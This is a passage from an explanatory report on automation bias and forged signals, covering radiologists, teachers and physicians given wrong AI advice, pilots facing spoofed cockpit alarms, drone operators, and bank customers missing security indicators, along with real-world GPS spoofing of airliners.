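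Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters chose the suggestions, so better AI models do not make the result obsolete. However, doctors may respond differently now that they have more experience with such tools.

Neither pair of figures shows how well the radiologists would have done alone. If a radiologist would have been right half the time alone, 80% accuracy with good advice was a 30-point gain and 20% with bad advice was a 30-point loss. If the radiologist would have been right 80% of the time alone, good advice added nothing and bad advice caused the whole 60-point difference. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the evidence that wrong AI advice harms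 doctors' performance as preliminary, partly because it comes from small or non-randomised studies and some trials lack the necessary comparison group.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did measure how well people performed without the AI. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and gave each three examinations of a hand or arm to assess. The participants first decided alone whether there was an injury or other abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, and finally the AI's verdict with its confidence as a percentage. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

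Accuracy rose by 13.4 points (from 49.2% to 62.6%) when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (from 62.3% to 57.5%) when it was wrong. Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of the feedback only when the AI was right, so the drop could be chance. The drop is also far smaller than the gap between right and wrong advice in the mammography experiment, and closer to the 7% of estimates in which Rosbach's pathologists gave up a correct assessment.

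The design may explain part of the difference. The radiographers had already given an answer, and people may be less willing to drop their own answer than to accept one that arrives with the image. Many also had little accuracy to lose. They were right about 52% of the time before any advice, barely better than chance, and 40 of the 94 took part on a mobile phone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another simulated study with a similar result. Among 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The size of this harm varies widely across experiments.

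Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, studied both doctors' diagnoses and what they do next. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo drafted and two radiologists checked. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

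Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a repeat scan, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. For cancers, the share fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was too low. For benign cases, it fell from 76% to 48% when the estimate was too high. False all-clears therefore reduced correct recommendations at least as much as false alarms did. Each of these subgroup percentages is based on only about 25 answers, and as in the mammography experiment, nobody answered without AI advice.

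AI training may not be enough to protect doctors from bad AI advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in which AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o while making diagnoses and were free to ignore it. The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who received some faulty recommendations with physicians who received only sound ones. According to Sánchez, the faulty advice still misled the trained physicians. This comparison cannot show how the physicians would have done without the model.

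### The same wrong grade under two names

People may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine or because any advice influences them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these explanations in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by changing only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved an 8, and too lenient in another, where it deserved a 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

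In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points from it when they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. Comparing teachers within the same field and county, and adjusting for characteristics such as age and experience, raises the difference to 0.30 points, the 22% that Goulas and his co-authors report. In the lenient version, the distance was between 1.8 and 1.9 points whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had given the mark, with no significant difference.

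Most of the error therefore had nothing to do with AI. The teachers seem to have moved towards the wrong mark even when it was attributed to a colleague, and the AI label added about a third of a point to the error in only one direction. The colleague's mark may also have looked more careless when it was wrong in one direction than in the other, which would change the comparison even if the teachers saw the AI no differently.

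In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou interprets the result this way: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." If that carries over to safety signals, a machine's false alarm would be more persuasive than its false all-clear, because a warning looks stricter. The radiology residents do not fit this pattern, since estimates that were too low misled them at least as badly as estimates that were too high. Grading a student and ruling out cancer may be too different for the same rule to apply to both.

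### How far expertise protects

In the medical experiments, people with less experience lost more accuracy when the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Less experienced | More experienced | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, BI-RADS category | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% | Right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, next step | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% | Right advice |
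| Rainey and colleagues, abnormality or not | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% | No advice |

The senior residents' results are the most encouraging. The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The senior residents' median rating fell from 5 for sensible estimates to 1 for misleading ones, so they could evidently tell when an estimate did not fit the case. The junior residents' median fell only from 4 to 3. They had some doubts about the misleading estimates but often followed them anyway.

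The juniors struggled partly because they lacked skill. Even with sensible estimates, they put only 44% of cancers in the right BI-RADS group. People who cannot judge a case are also unable to judge advice about it, which supports the objection that deferring to a machine can be rational.

But expertise did not protect everyone. Very experienced radiologists still got most images wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and the professional pilots shut down a healthy engine. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or called themselves good with technology. Goulas and his co-authors warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain, but general education and ease with computers may protect people less than skill at the particular task does.

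An overseer may also have few chances to learn to tell false signals from real ones. A radiologist reads thousands of images and eventually learns the outcome of many of them. A plant operator may never see the kind of emergency an alarm is meant to detect, and so may not know how a false alarm differs from a real one even after thirty years on the job.

### Explanations and confidence figures

People can take an AI's explanation as a sign that nothing is wrong, even though designers often add explanations to help people catch the AI's mistakes. A heatmap that highlights the wrong bone should make a radiographer suspicious, and a low confidence figure should prompt a second look.

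Rainey's experiment allows a partial test, since participants saw the heatmap before they saw the AI's verdict. When the AI was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heatmap. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and then to 57.5% after the verdict. Most of the fall came before participants had seen the verdict, although these differences may be due to chance.

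The evidence is firmer for examinations that did contain an abnormality, on which accuracy fell significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%, when participants saw the heatmap, and rose to 72.4% when they saw the verdict. A heatmap that highlights healthy bone could draw attention away from a fracture elsewhere, or make a radiographer think that the AI had found nothing there. The experiment cannot show which happened. It also does not show that heatmaps increased trust, because participants' ratings of their trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 over the study.

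The AI's confidence figures were a poor guide in at least some cases. It gave the wrong verdict with 99.3% confidence for one patient with an abnormality, and the right verdict with 83.6% confidence for another. Rainey and colleagues always showed radiographers the percentage together with the verdict, so they could not measure the percentage's separate effect.

A precise number may also influence people before they have looked at anything else. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) argues this about software that estimates how much of an essay came from AI. A reading of "AI content: 87%" looks exact and authoritative even to teachers who know the software makes mistakes, and it may become the starting point for their judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Greek teachers' marks are consistent with this, since many stayed too close to the 5 even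 though the evidence for a different mark was on the same page.

Romeo and Conti's review provides the broadest evidence, covering 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Very technical or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review leaves out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, so it may have missed relevant experiments.

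Romeo and Conti also discuss earlier research suggesting that people over-trust a system more when its output is harder to check. So one way to tell a useful explanation from a harmful one is whether it makes checking easier. An AI that marks a suspected fracture does this if the radiographer can then see the crack. But when the AI gives a fluent account of why the bone is healthy, the radiographer still has to search the whole image and may feel less need to do so.

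Explanations protect overseers less against forged signals than against ordinary mistakes. An AI that receives a false temperature reading can accurately explain how that reading led to its verdict. The overseer would find the reasoning sound and would need a separate thermometer to discover that the reading was false.

### People who ignore good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, in which people get little benefit from advice that is better than their own judgment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and others only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

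In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, although the same shadow on an X-ray may mislead both the radiologist and the AI. An overseer makes a similar mistake by counting two screens that display the same sensor as two pieces of evidence.

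Some people also resist advice because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 computer science students judged recommendations about security threats, some labelled as coming from an AI and others as coming from a human. They tended to disagree with those labelled as AI, although students with more security expertise were more likely to agree with the recommendations. The Greek teachers showed the opposite tendency for harsh marks, so an AI label does not always affect trust in the same way.

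Over-trust and under-use can occur in the same profession, and even in the same person. Signal detection theory helps to explain how. A person's general willingness to accept advice works like an alarm's threshold, and someone who becomes less willing follows less bad advice but also less good advice. The experimenters would like to see people get better at telling good advice from bad, which corresponds to a higher d′. The senior residents had that ability, but Skitka's students had little of it, since they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions even with the correct readings on the same screen.

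### Error rates in the laboratory and in practice

Critics can point out that 12 of the 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, far more than would be wrong in a usable product. The same criticism applies to the radiography experiment, in which the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, and to the study of radiology residents, in which about half of the risk estimates they saw were misleading. With error rates this high, the experiments provide little evidence of how much harm an AI would do in an ordinary clinic.

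If the inexperienced radiologists are 79.7% accurate after a right suggestion and 19.8% accurate after a wrong one, their overall accuracy is about 62% when 30% of suggestions are wrong. It rises to about 78% when only 3% are wrong, so most of the harm disappears.

Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. If the radiologists sometimes trusted the AI too much, the benefits still outweighed the harm.

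But a low error rate can make each remaining error more dangerous. Romeo and Conti note that people tend to check a system less when they think it is highly reliable. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion twice a year has much less reason to be suspicious than one who sees one every few minutes. The laboratory studies may therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice while understating how likely a person is to accept any one piece of it.

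Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted wrong readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. This is a better result than in several of the experiments, but the rate of acceptance is still high for a mistake that clinicians can check on the trace itself.

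The objection is also weaker for forged signals, because a forger may need to fool the overseer only once. The chance that an overseer accepts a particular wrong signal then matters more than how often the system is wrong in an average year.

Long use of a good aid may also leave people less able to work without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics used AI routinely, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. Afterward, that rate fell to 22.4%. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop.

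## Experiments in which the signal itself is forged

In the experiments described so far, a wrong signal represented a fault or an honest mistake. Other researchers have acted as attackers and falsified what people saw in a cockpit, on a drone operator's map or on a bank's website. Many of their participants already used the real equipment at work or at home, so they had come to trust it outside the laboratory.

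### Three false signals in an airliner cockpit

In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) had 30 airline pilots fly a simulator while false signals reached three of its safety systems. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, later published a peer-reviewed account, *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020). All the pilots were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been until they moved to larger Airbus aircraft, and the captains had a median of 19 years of commercial flying. Each pilot made a practice flight and then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different false signal. After each of these three, the experimenter interviewed the pilot and explained the attack.

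One false signal came from the collision avoidance system, which first alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft. If that aircraft keeps coming closer, the system issues a command to climb, descend or hold vertical speed, which the crew must follow within seconds. Crews can leave the system on full alerts, limit it to traffic messages without commands, or switch it off by putting it on standby. In the experiment, nonexistent aircraft appeared to close in on the pilot up to ten times in a flight.

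All but one of the pilots followed the commands for as long as they kept the system on full alerts. But 26 of the 30 eventually switched it to a lower setting, after an average of 4.5 commands. Of these, 15 finished the flight with traffic messages only and 11 with the system on standby. Three of the four who kept full alerts also suspected that the traffic was false, but they thought lowering the setting was riskier than continuing to obey the commands. The fourth did not know that the simulator allowed a lower setting. Six pilots made additional manoeuvres on their own initiative to avoid the traffic, and two flew back to the airport they had left.

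The ground proximity system warns a crew that the aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. As the pilots came in to land, it sounded a false alarm to pull up when they were safe, about 500 feet above the ground. Twenty of them abandoned the landing and climbed away (a go-around), and they described the decision as automatic. Most reacted before descending another 100 feet, which takes about nine seconds at a normal rate of descent. The other ten landed. Seven of these had recognised the alarm as false, and five of the seven felt able to ignore it because the weather was good.

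The alarm sounded again when the 20 pilots made a second approach. Eight landed with it sounding, 11 switched the system off, and only one climbed away this time. That pilot switched the system off on a third approach, bringing the total who did so to 12.

The third system, the glideslope, is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the correct part of the runway. The false beam led to the far end of the runway, about 350 feet above the correct path. No alarm sounded, and the cockpit display showed the aircraft on course, so this was a false all-clear. The heights printed on the approach chart contradicted the display, as did a row of lights beside the runway, which turn white when an aircraft is too high.

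Twenty-six pilots went around, at a mean height of 930 feet and just over a minute before touchdown. The other four had a good view of the runway and landed anyway. Of the 26, nine then finished the flight using satellite navigation, eight kept using the landing system's left-right guidance, six landed by eye, two asked a controller for radar guidance, and one used a radio beacon.

| Of 30 pilots | False collision alerts | False terrain warning | False glideslope |
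|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 29 followed the commands | 20 went around | 26 went around |
| Later response | 26 turned the system down or off | 12 switched the system off | 25 would not trust it on a second approach |
| Felt that the aircraft was less safe | 28 | 14 | 19 |
| Would do the same in a real aircraft | 30 | 27 | 28 |

### Obedience, then distrust

With both alarms, most pilots obeyed at first and later stopped trusting the system. Obedience and distrust can each be useful to an attacker, but for different purposes.

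Pilots who obey forged signals disrupt flights. Smith and colleagues estimate that an abandoned landing used $77 to $205 of extra fuel at 2019 prices, depending on the aircraft and not counting the second approach. A diversion to another airport costs an airline between £10,000 and £80,000. Obeying also carries some physical danger, because a pilot who follows a false command to climb may enter the path of a real aircraft, and a steep manoeuvre can injure people moving about the cabin.

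This kind of disruption soon wears off. In the terrain experiment, 20 in 30 pilots went around on the first approach, but only one in 20 did on the second. Smith and colleagues conclude that the attack "lacks longevity". An attacker who wanted only to delay flights would have to target another aircraft.

For an attacker who wants to hide a real danger, making pilots distrust their alerts can be more useful than getting them to obey a false command. A false command works once, and only while somebody is producing it, but a system on standby stays silent until the pilot turns it on again. The attacker also doesn't need a way to block genuine alarms if the pilots silence them. In this experiment, eleven pilots silenced their collision alerts after a handful of false ones.

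Still, a pilot who has switched off an alarm knows that its silence means nothing, and can keep a better lookout or ask a controller about nearby traffic. The pump's overseer had no idea that anyone had silenced half the alarms. Pilots who kept the traffic messages gave up only part of the system. Smith and colleagues call that setting a fair balance, because it spares the crew forced manoeuvres without hiding the traffic. Distrust also helps the attacker only if a real danger arises while the alarm is off. The land around the simulated airport was mostly flat, and most of the pilots who switched off the terrain alarm were sure of their position, but the same decision among mountains at night could kill everyone on board.

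The false glideslope signal indicated safety, so distrusting it protected the pilots, who switched to another source of guidance. An attacker could gain from the switch only if they had falsified that source too. This is conceivable for the nine pilots who switched to satellite navigation, which outsiders can also falsify.

### What the simulator could not reproduce

Each pilot flew alone, whereas an airliner has two pilots who check each other. The experimenter pressed buttons on request and acted as air traffic control, but gave no help with decisions. The cockpit consisted of two gaming computers with general-purpose controls. They ran a model of the larger A330 because no reliable A320 model was available. On average, the pilots said the set-up limited them "somewhat".

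They also knew that the study was about cyber attacks, although not when an attack would come or what form it would take. All of them faced the three attacks in the same order and heard an explanation after each, so by the last flight they had learned about two forgeries. The false aircraft did not always fly as real aircraft do, which may have given them away. These conditions probably made the pilots suspicious sooner than a crew on a routine flight would be. An unsuspecting crew might obey more than 4.5 commands before turning the system down.

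Three of the ten pilots who landed despite the terrain alarm said they would have gone around in a real aircraft, which would raise the number who went around from 20 to 23. Pilots also said that tiredness, bad weather or unfamiliar terrain would change what they did. The alarm was realistic enough, since transmissions from a military radar have caused unexplained terrain warnings near an airport.

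No pilots flew the same routes with a genuine fault for comparison, so the experiment does not show that people treat forged alarms differently from broken ones. Many of the pilots thought the collision system was malfunctioning. The researchers measured trust only during the flight, so it is unknown whether pilots would trust the alarms less in the next aircraft they flew, or for how long. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for such attacks would be valuable, but some warned that careless training could teach crews to ignore their safety systems.

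### False positions without an alarm

Except with the glideslope, the airline pilots had an alarm to react to. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false navigation data and no alarm. The students flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft, on three short flights. The false data led towards the wrong airport on one flight and the wrong runway on another, and on the third the displayed speed dropped to zero. Some other displays and gauges stayed correct throughout, so a student who compared the instruments could find the contradiction.

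The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. Beginners took 52.3 seconds, and those with a commercial licence or an instructor's rating took 42.0. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but they give the test's threshold as 7.71, when it should be about 3.35 for three groups totalling 30 people. The ten-second advantage is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly.

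Every student seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. A pilot who stops trusting a false display is safer even if they are wrong about the cause, but one who suspects a single broken instrument may go on trusting others that depend on the same false signal. The more experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure. Some students flew in ways that would have been seriously hazardous in a real aircraft, perhaps partly because nothing was at stake.

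The conditions were harsher than those on an ordinary flight because the researchers removed all the backup systems and alarms that might have caught the false data, and no air traffic controller was watching for an aircraft off its route. The researchers timed the students' gaze with a stopwatch instead of eye-tracking equipment.

People are better at spotting a forged signal when something prompts them to check and they have a source the forger has not touched. M. L. Cummings and her colleagues at Duke University tested this with drones. The operator's map shows a drone's position according to satellite signals, while the drone's camera shows the ground actually below it. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) proposes having people compare the camera view with the map to back up automatic detectors, which still make mistakes.

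Thirty-six volunteers, with an average age of 25, each supervised three simulated drones in one session and six in another. Each person received 15 warnings that a particular drone might have been hacked, seven of which were false. After each warning, the volunteer compared the camera view with the map and decided whether to take over the drone and send it home. Without dedicated training in how to search, the volunteers recognised 78% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 84% of the false warnings. In signal detection theory, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, roughly midway between those of the two warning aids that Wiczorek and Meyer built.

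*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examines how the same volunteers made 641 of these location checks. In 59% of the checks, the volunteers compared patterns of roads, and they were wrong 15.0% of the time. They were wrong 20.4% of the time when they went by the type of terrain, and 19.3% when they went by landmarks. The researchers used the results to design software that plans a drone's route and advises the operator when to check its location.

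These rates apply to people who had just received a warning that was right about half the time. If only one warning in 20 were right and the volunteers judged as well as before, about four in five of the drones they sent home would be working normally. The experiment also did not test whether people would notice a false position without a warning, as Durieux's students had to. The method works only if nobody has altered the camera's picture as well.

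### Bank customers who lost the signs of safety

Web browsers and banks have long used signs of safety to protect people from forged websites, such as a padlock in the browser window or a picture that the customer chose earlier. A forged copy of a bank's page may lack one of these signs, but that protects customers only if they notice it is missing.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested 67 customers of one American bank, who logged in several times to look up harmless details such as the date of their last statement. Some participants played a doctor with a test account, while others used their own accounts and passwords. The researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" at the start of the web address, which show that a connection is encrypted. At the next login they also removed the customer's chosen picture. At the last login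 they put a full-page warning in front of the login page, advising customers to close the website.

| Participants who typed a password | All | Using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because Schechter and colleagues left out people whose behaviour they could not confirm. Nobody who continued past the missing padlock mentioned it when asked about difficulties with the task, but three participants later brought up the encryption signs, so at least some knew about them.

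A notice with a spelling mistake replaced the picture and said that the bank was upgrading the feature. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without their picture, but most accepted the notice. The operators at Three Mile Island had likewise accepted an ordinary explanation for a hot pipe. A forger who cannot copy a safety signal may therefore need only a plausible excuse for why it is missing.

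The picture could also falsely reassure people. Banks told customers that they could safely enter a password if they saw it, but an attacker positioned between customer and bank can capture the real picture and show it. One participant ignored the full-page warning because his picture had reappeared.

People using their own accounts, with their own money at stake, behaved significantly more safely than the role players as a whole. Telling some role players that their character was worried about password security had no measurable benefit. The difference between people using their own accounts and role players is a reason for caution about experiments in which participants have nothing to lose, including the flight simulator experiments.

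Most participants were students, and they used university computers in a university building, where they may have felt safe. Three other people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy worries, so the results may leave out the most careful customers. Counting these three as people who would have stopped would barely change the figures for the padlock and the picture. The clues always came in the same order, so the earlier ones may have put people on guard before the warning appeared. The warning was also new to almost everyone, and Schechter and colleagues point out that people who see such a page often may become complacent about it.

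The researchers kept every customer's connection encrypted throughout, so the danger was not real. They would deceive participants only into thinking they were less safe than they were. This rule protected the customers, but it also meant that the researchers could not show anyone a forged sign of safety while a real password was at risk.

### The padlock

A sign of safety can fail even when people look for it, if they misunderstand what it means. The padlock showed that outsiders could not read or alter data travelling between the browser and the website, but not that the website was honest. A fraudulent site can have an encrypted connection at about the same cost as an honest one. By the rule from signalling theory, people could not use the padlock to tell the two apart, because a faker lost nothing by displaying it.

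In an online survey for *Through the Frosted Glass*, Renkema-Padmos and Baum (2014) showed 3,001 people a screenshot of a bank or email login page and asked whether the website was secure. Some of the pages were fakes with a slightly misspelled address, and some of these fakes also had a forged green tint in the address bar, a colour that browsers used for verified sites. The tint made no measurable difference. After a correction for careless answers, 35% of people called the fakes with the tint secure, compared with 34% for the fakes without it and 58% for the genuine pages.

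In a smaller follow-up survey, Renkema-Padmos and Baum removed the padlock from the genuine email page, and the share of people who called the page secure fell from 71% to 48%. The survey asked directly about security, while the bank's customers were busy looking up a statement date, which may explain why nobody in the bank experiment stopped at a missing padlock. People can use a sign when a question draws their attention to it and still overlook its absence in daily life. Lecturers at the University of Washington (2020) use the bank experiment to teach a similar lesson, that users don't notice when an indicator is absent.

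Google tried to make the signs in its Chrome browser clearer. Harris, Walker and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, surveyed 1,329 people about the signs, then tested forty icons and seven short texts on thousands more. Most of those surveyed were comfortable with technology and had at least a basic idea of what the sign for an encrypted connection meant, but many did not recognise the sign for an unencrypted connection, the one that should have made them stop. Chrome adopted the three new signs the researchers proposed.

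*The Padlock Icon Should Be Removed from Browsers*, an opinion piece, reports that Google replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in version 117 of Chrome in 2023, after research by the browser's security team showed that the padlock misled people. On iPhones, Chrome removed the padlock altogether. The piece argues that this may not be enough, because clicking the new icon still brings up the words "Connection is secure" and people have had twenty years to learn the padlock's old meaning.

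### Why crews obey and customers overlook

The airline pilots obeyed a forged alarm within seconds, while the bank's customers overlooked a missing security indicator. Training could explain the difference, since pilots rehearse their response to a terrain warning and must follow a collision command, whereas bank customers get a few lines of advice that they are free to ignore. The signals themselves could also explain it, because an alarm interrupts whatever its listener is doing, while a page without a padlock looks almost the same as a page with one.

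The bank experiment helps separate the two explanations, because the same untrained people saw both kinds of signal. None stopped for the missing padlock, but 27 of 57 stopped for the full-page warning, including 14 of the 22 who were using their own accounts. Participants' earlier suspicions may partly explain this, but the warning was also much harder to miss. So untrained people respond to danger signals too, though less reliably than pilots.

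Besides a conspicuous signal, routine checks helped the pilots. More of them went around because of the false glideslope, which set off no alarm, than because of the false terrain warning. Pilots approaching a runway already compare the aircraft's height with the chart and look for the runway lights, so they came across the contradiction during their normal work. By contrast, a bank customer can type a password and find a statement date without ever checking the padlock. The pilots' check came late, though, and in thick cloud the runway lights might have appeared only when there was very little time left to climb away.

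## Aircraft in service: false warnings from satellite-navigation interference

Since September 2023, crews on passenger flights have heard "pull up" warnings while miles above the nearest ground. The aircraft's terrain alarm gives these warnings in error when the aircraft picks up false GPS signals. Military units send most of these signals to mislead drones and missiles, but airliners passing near a war receive them too. The first large account of the problem was OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP is a network of people who work in international flight operations, and 950 pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and officials took part in the workgroup.

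The airline pilots in the simulator study knew they were taking part in research on cyber attacks. Crews in service get false warnings on real passenger flights, so their reactions are better evidence of what people do when an outsider corrupts an alarm. But these crews are not a random sample, and most accounts of their reactions come from crews who chose to report them.

The interference takes two forms. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with noise, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, altitude or time.

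A terrain warning caused by spoofing is partly a fault and partly a forgery. Somebody falsifies the position on purpose, but the warning is a side effect that the sender may not know about. OPSGROUP found no example of a targeted attack on a civil aircraft. The false warnings are therefore not timed to fool a crew, and many are easy to recognise. A forger trying to deceive a particular crew could be harder to detect.

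### How a false altitude sets off the alarm

Airliners have two kinds of terrain warning. The basic kind uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. Spoofing does not affect it, but it gives little notice of a mountain ahead. The enhanced kind compares the aircraft's calculated position with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways, and warns of ground in the aircraft's path. It can take its horizontal position from another instrument if GPS fails, but it relies on GPS for altitude.

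Suppose an airliner is cruising at 36,000 feet, and false signals place it at 3,000 feet among hills that rise to 4,000. The computer's map shows a hill ahead, which triggers a warning to pull up. For this to happen, the computer must have the wrong altitude, not just the wrong map position, because no mountain on Earth reaches 36,000 feet.

In early 2024, Boeing 777 pilot Thierry Oriol described such warnings to the news agency AFP, whose report TRT World published as *False GPS signal surge near conflict zones complicates flight operation*. Some crews got warnings during cruise to pull the stick back as far as possible and apply full power. On one departure from Beirut, an aircraft's systems showed it at the height of the Alps.

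Interference can also stop real warnings from sounding. The *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists both false and missing "pull up" calls as possible effects. OPSGROUP expects almost every spoofed flight to lose its enhanced warnings. The same device can therefore give a false alarm over the sea and, a few hours later, fail to warn the crew about a mountain.

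### Why the alarm stays unreliable

The terrain alarm doesn't always return to normal when an aircraft leaves the area of interference, because the terrain computer may keep some of the false position and altitude in memory after the GPS receiver has recovered. According to OPSGROUP, this is why crews get surprise warnings as they approach their destination, long after the false signals have stopped.

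The receiver may also seem to recover after spoofing and then fail again. It stores data on each satellite's orbit, and spoofing can leave some of that data false. At first the position looks right, because the receiver has good data for the satellites overhead. An hour or more later, other satellites rise, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits, and the position goes wrong again. OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case. It gives as a possible example a flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024 that met spoofing early on and had an erratic recorded track for the rest of the way.

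IATA has firmer evidence that receivers can be slow to recover from interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases.

Pilots can set the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, to disregard GPS. OPSGROUP found that many crews believe this turns off the GPS receiver and protects the terrain alarm, but it does neither. Crews who have taken this precaution may therefore trust a false terrain warning too much, because they think they have removed its cause.

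### What the counts include

OPSGROUP estimates that about 300 flights a day received false signals in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Its total for the month to 15 August was 41,000 flights, or about 1,300 a day. Researchers derived these figures from the positions aircraft broadcast, a method that misses some cases.

Later counts measure different things. *Operational Challenges and Best Practices in Managing GNSS RFI*, by Captain Treekun Treeriya, gives figures for Thai Airways. IATA collects data that aircraft record automatically, through a programme of over 300 airlines and other operators. Hunt's CNN article *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) quotes an estimate by Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference and also supplied OPSGROUP's figures.

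| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | Flights that received false signals | About 300 a day in early 2024, 1,500 by August |
| Treeriya | Thai Airways flights that received false signals, 2024–2025 | 499 of 2,793 (17.9%) |
| IATA | Losses of the GPS signal, from any cause | 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| Hunt | Flights affected by GPS interference, early 2026 | About 900 a day |

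Of these figures, Treeriya's 255 "pull up" events are the closest to a count of false terrain warnings. They occurred on at most about half of the 499 spoofed flights, and on fewer if some flights had several. He does not define the 2,793 flights, which may be only those through areas of known interference, so the 17.9% may not hold for the whole airline.

The IATA figures suggest that GPS losses doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then levelled off. They cannot show whether spoofing did the same, because IATA is still developing a way to record it. *Цифрова пастка* ("Digital trap"), a Ukrainian news article from OBOZ.UA based on a report in The Telegraph, gives 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Single days are weak evidence of a trend, but the 2026 figure gives no sign that spoofing is declining.

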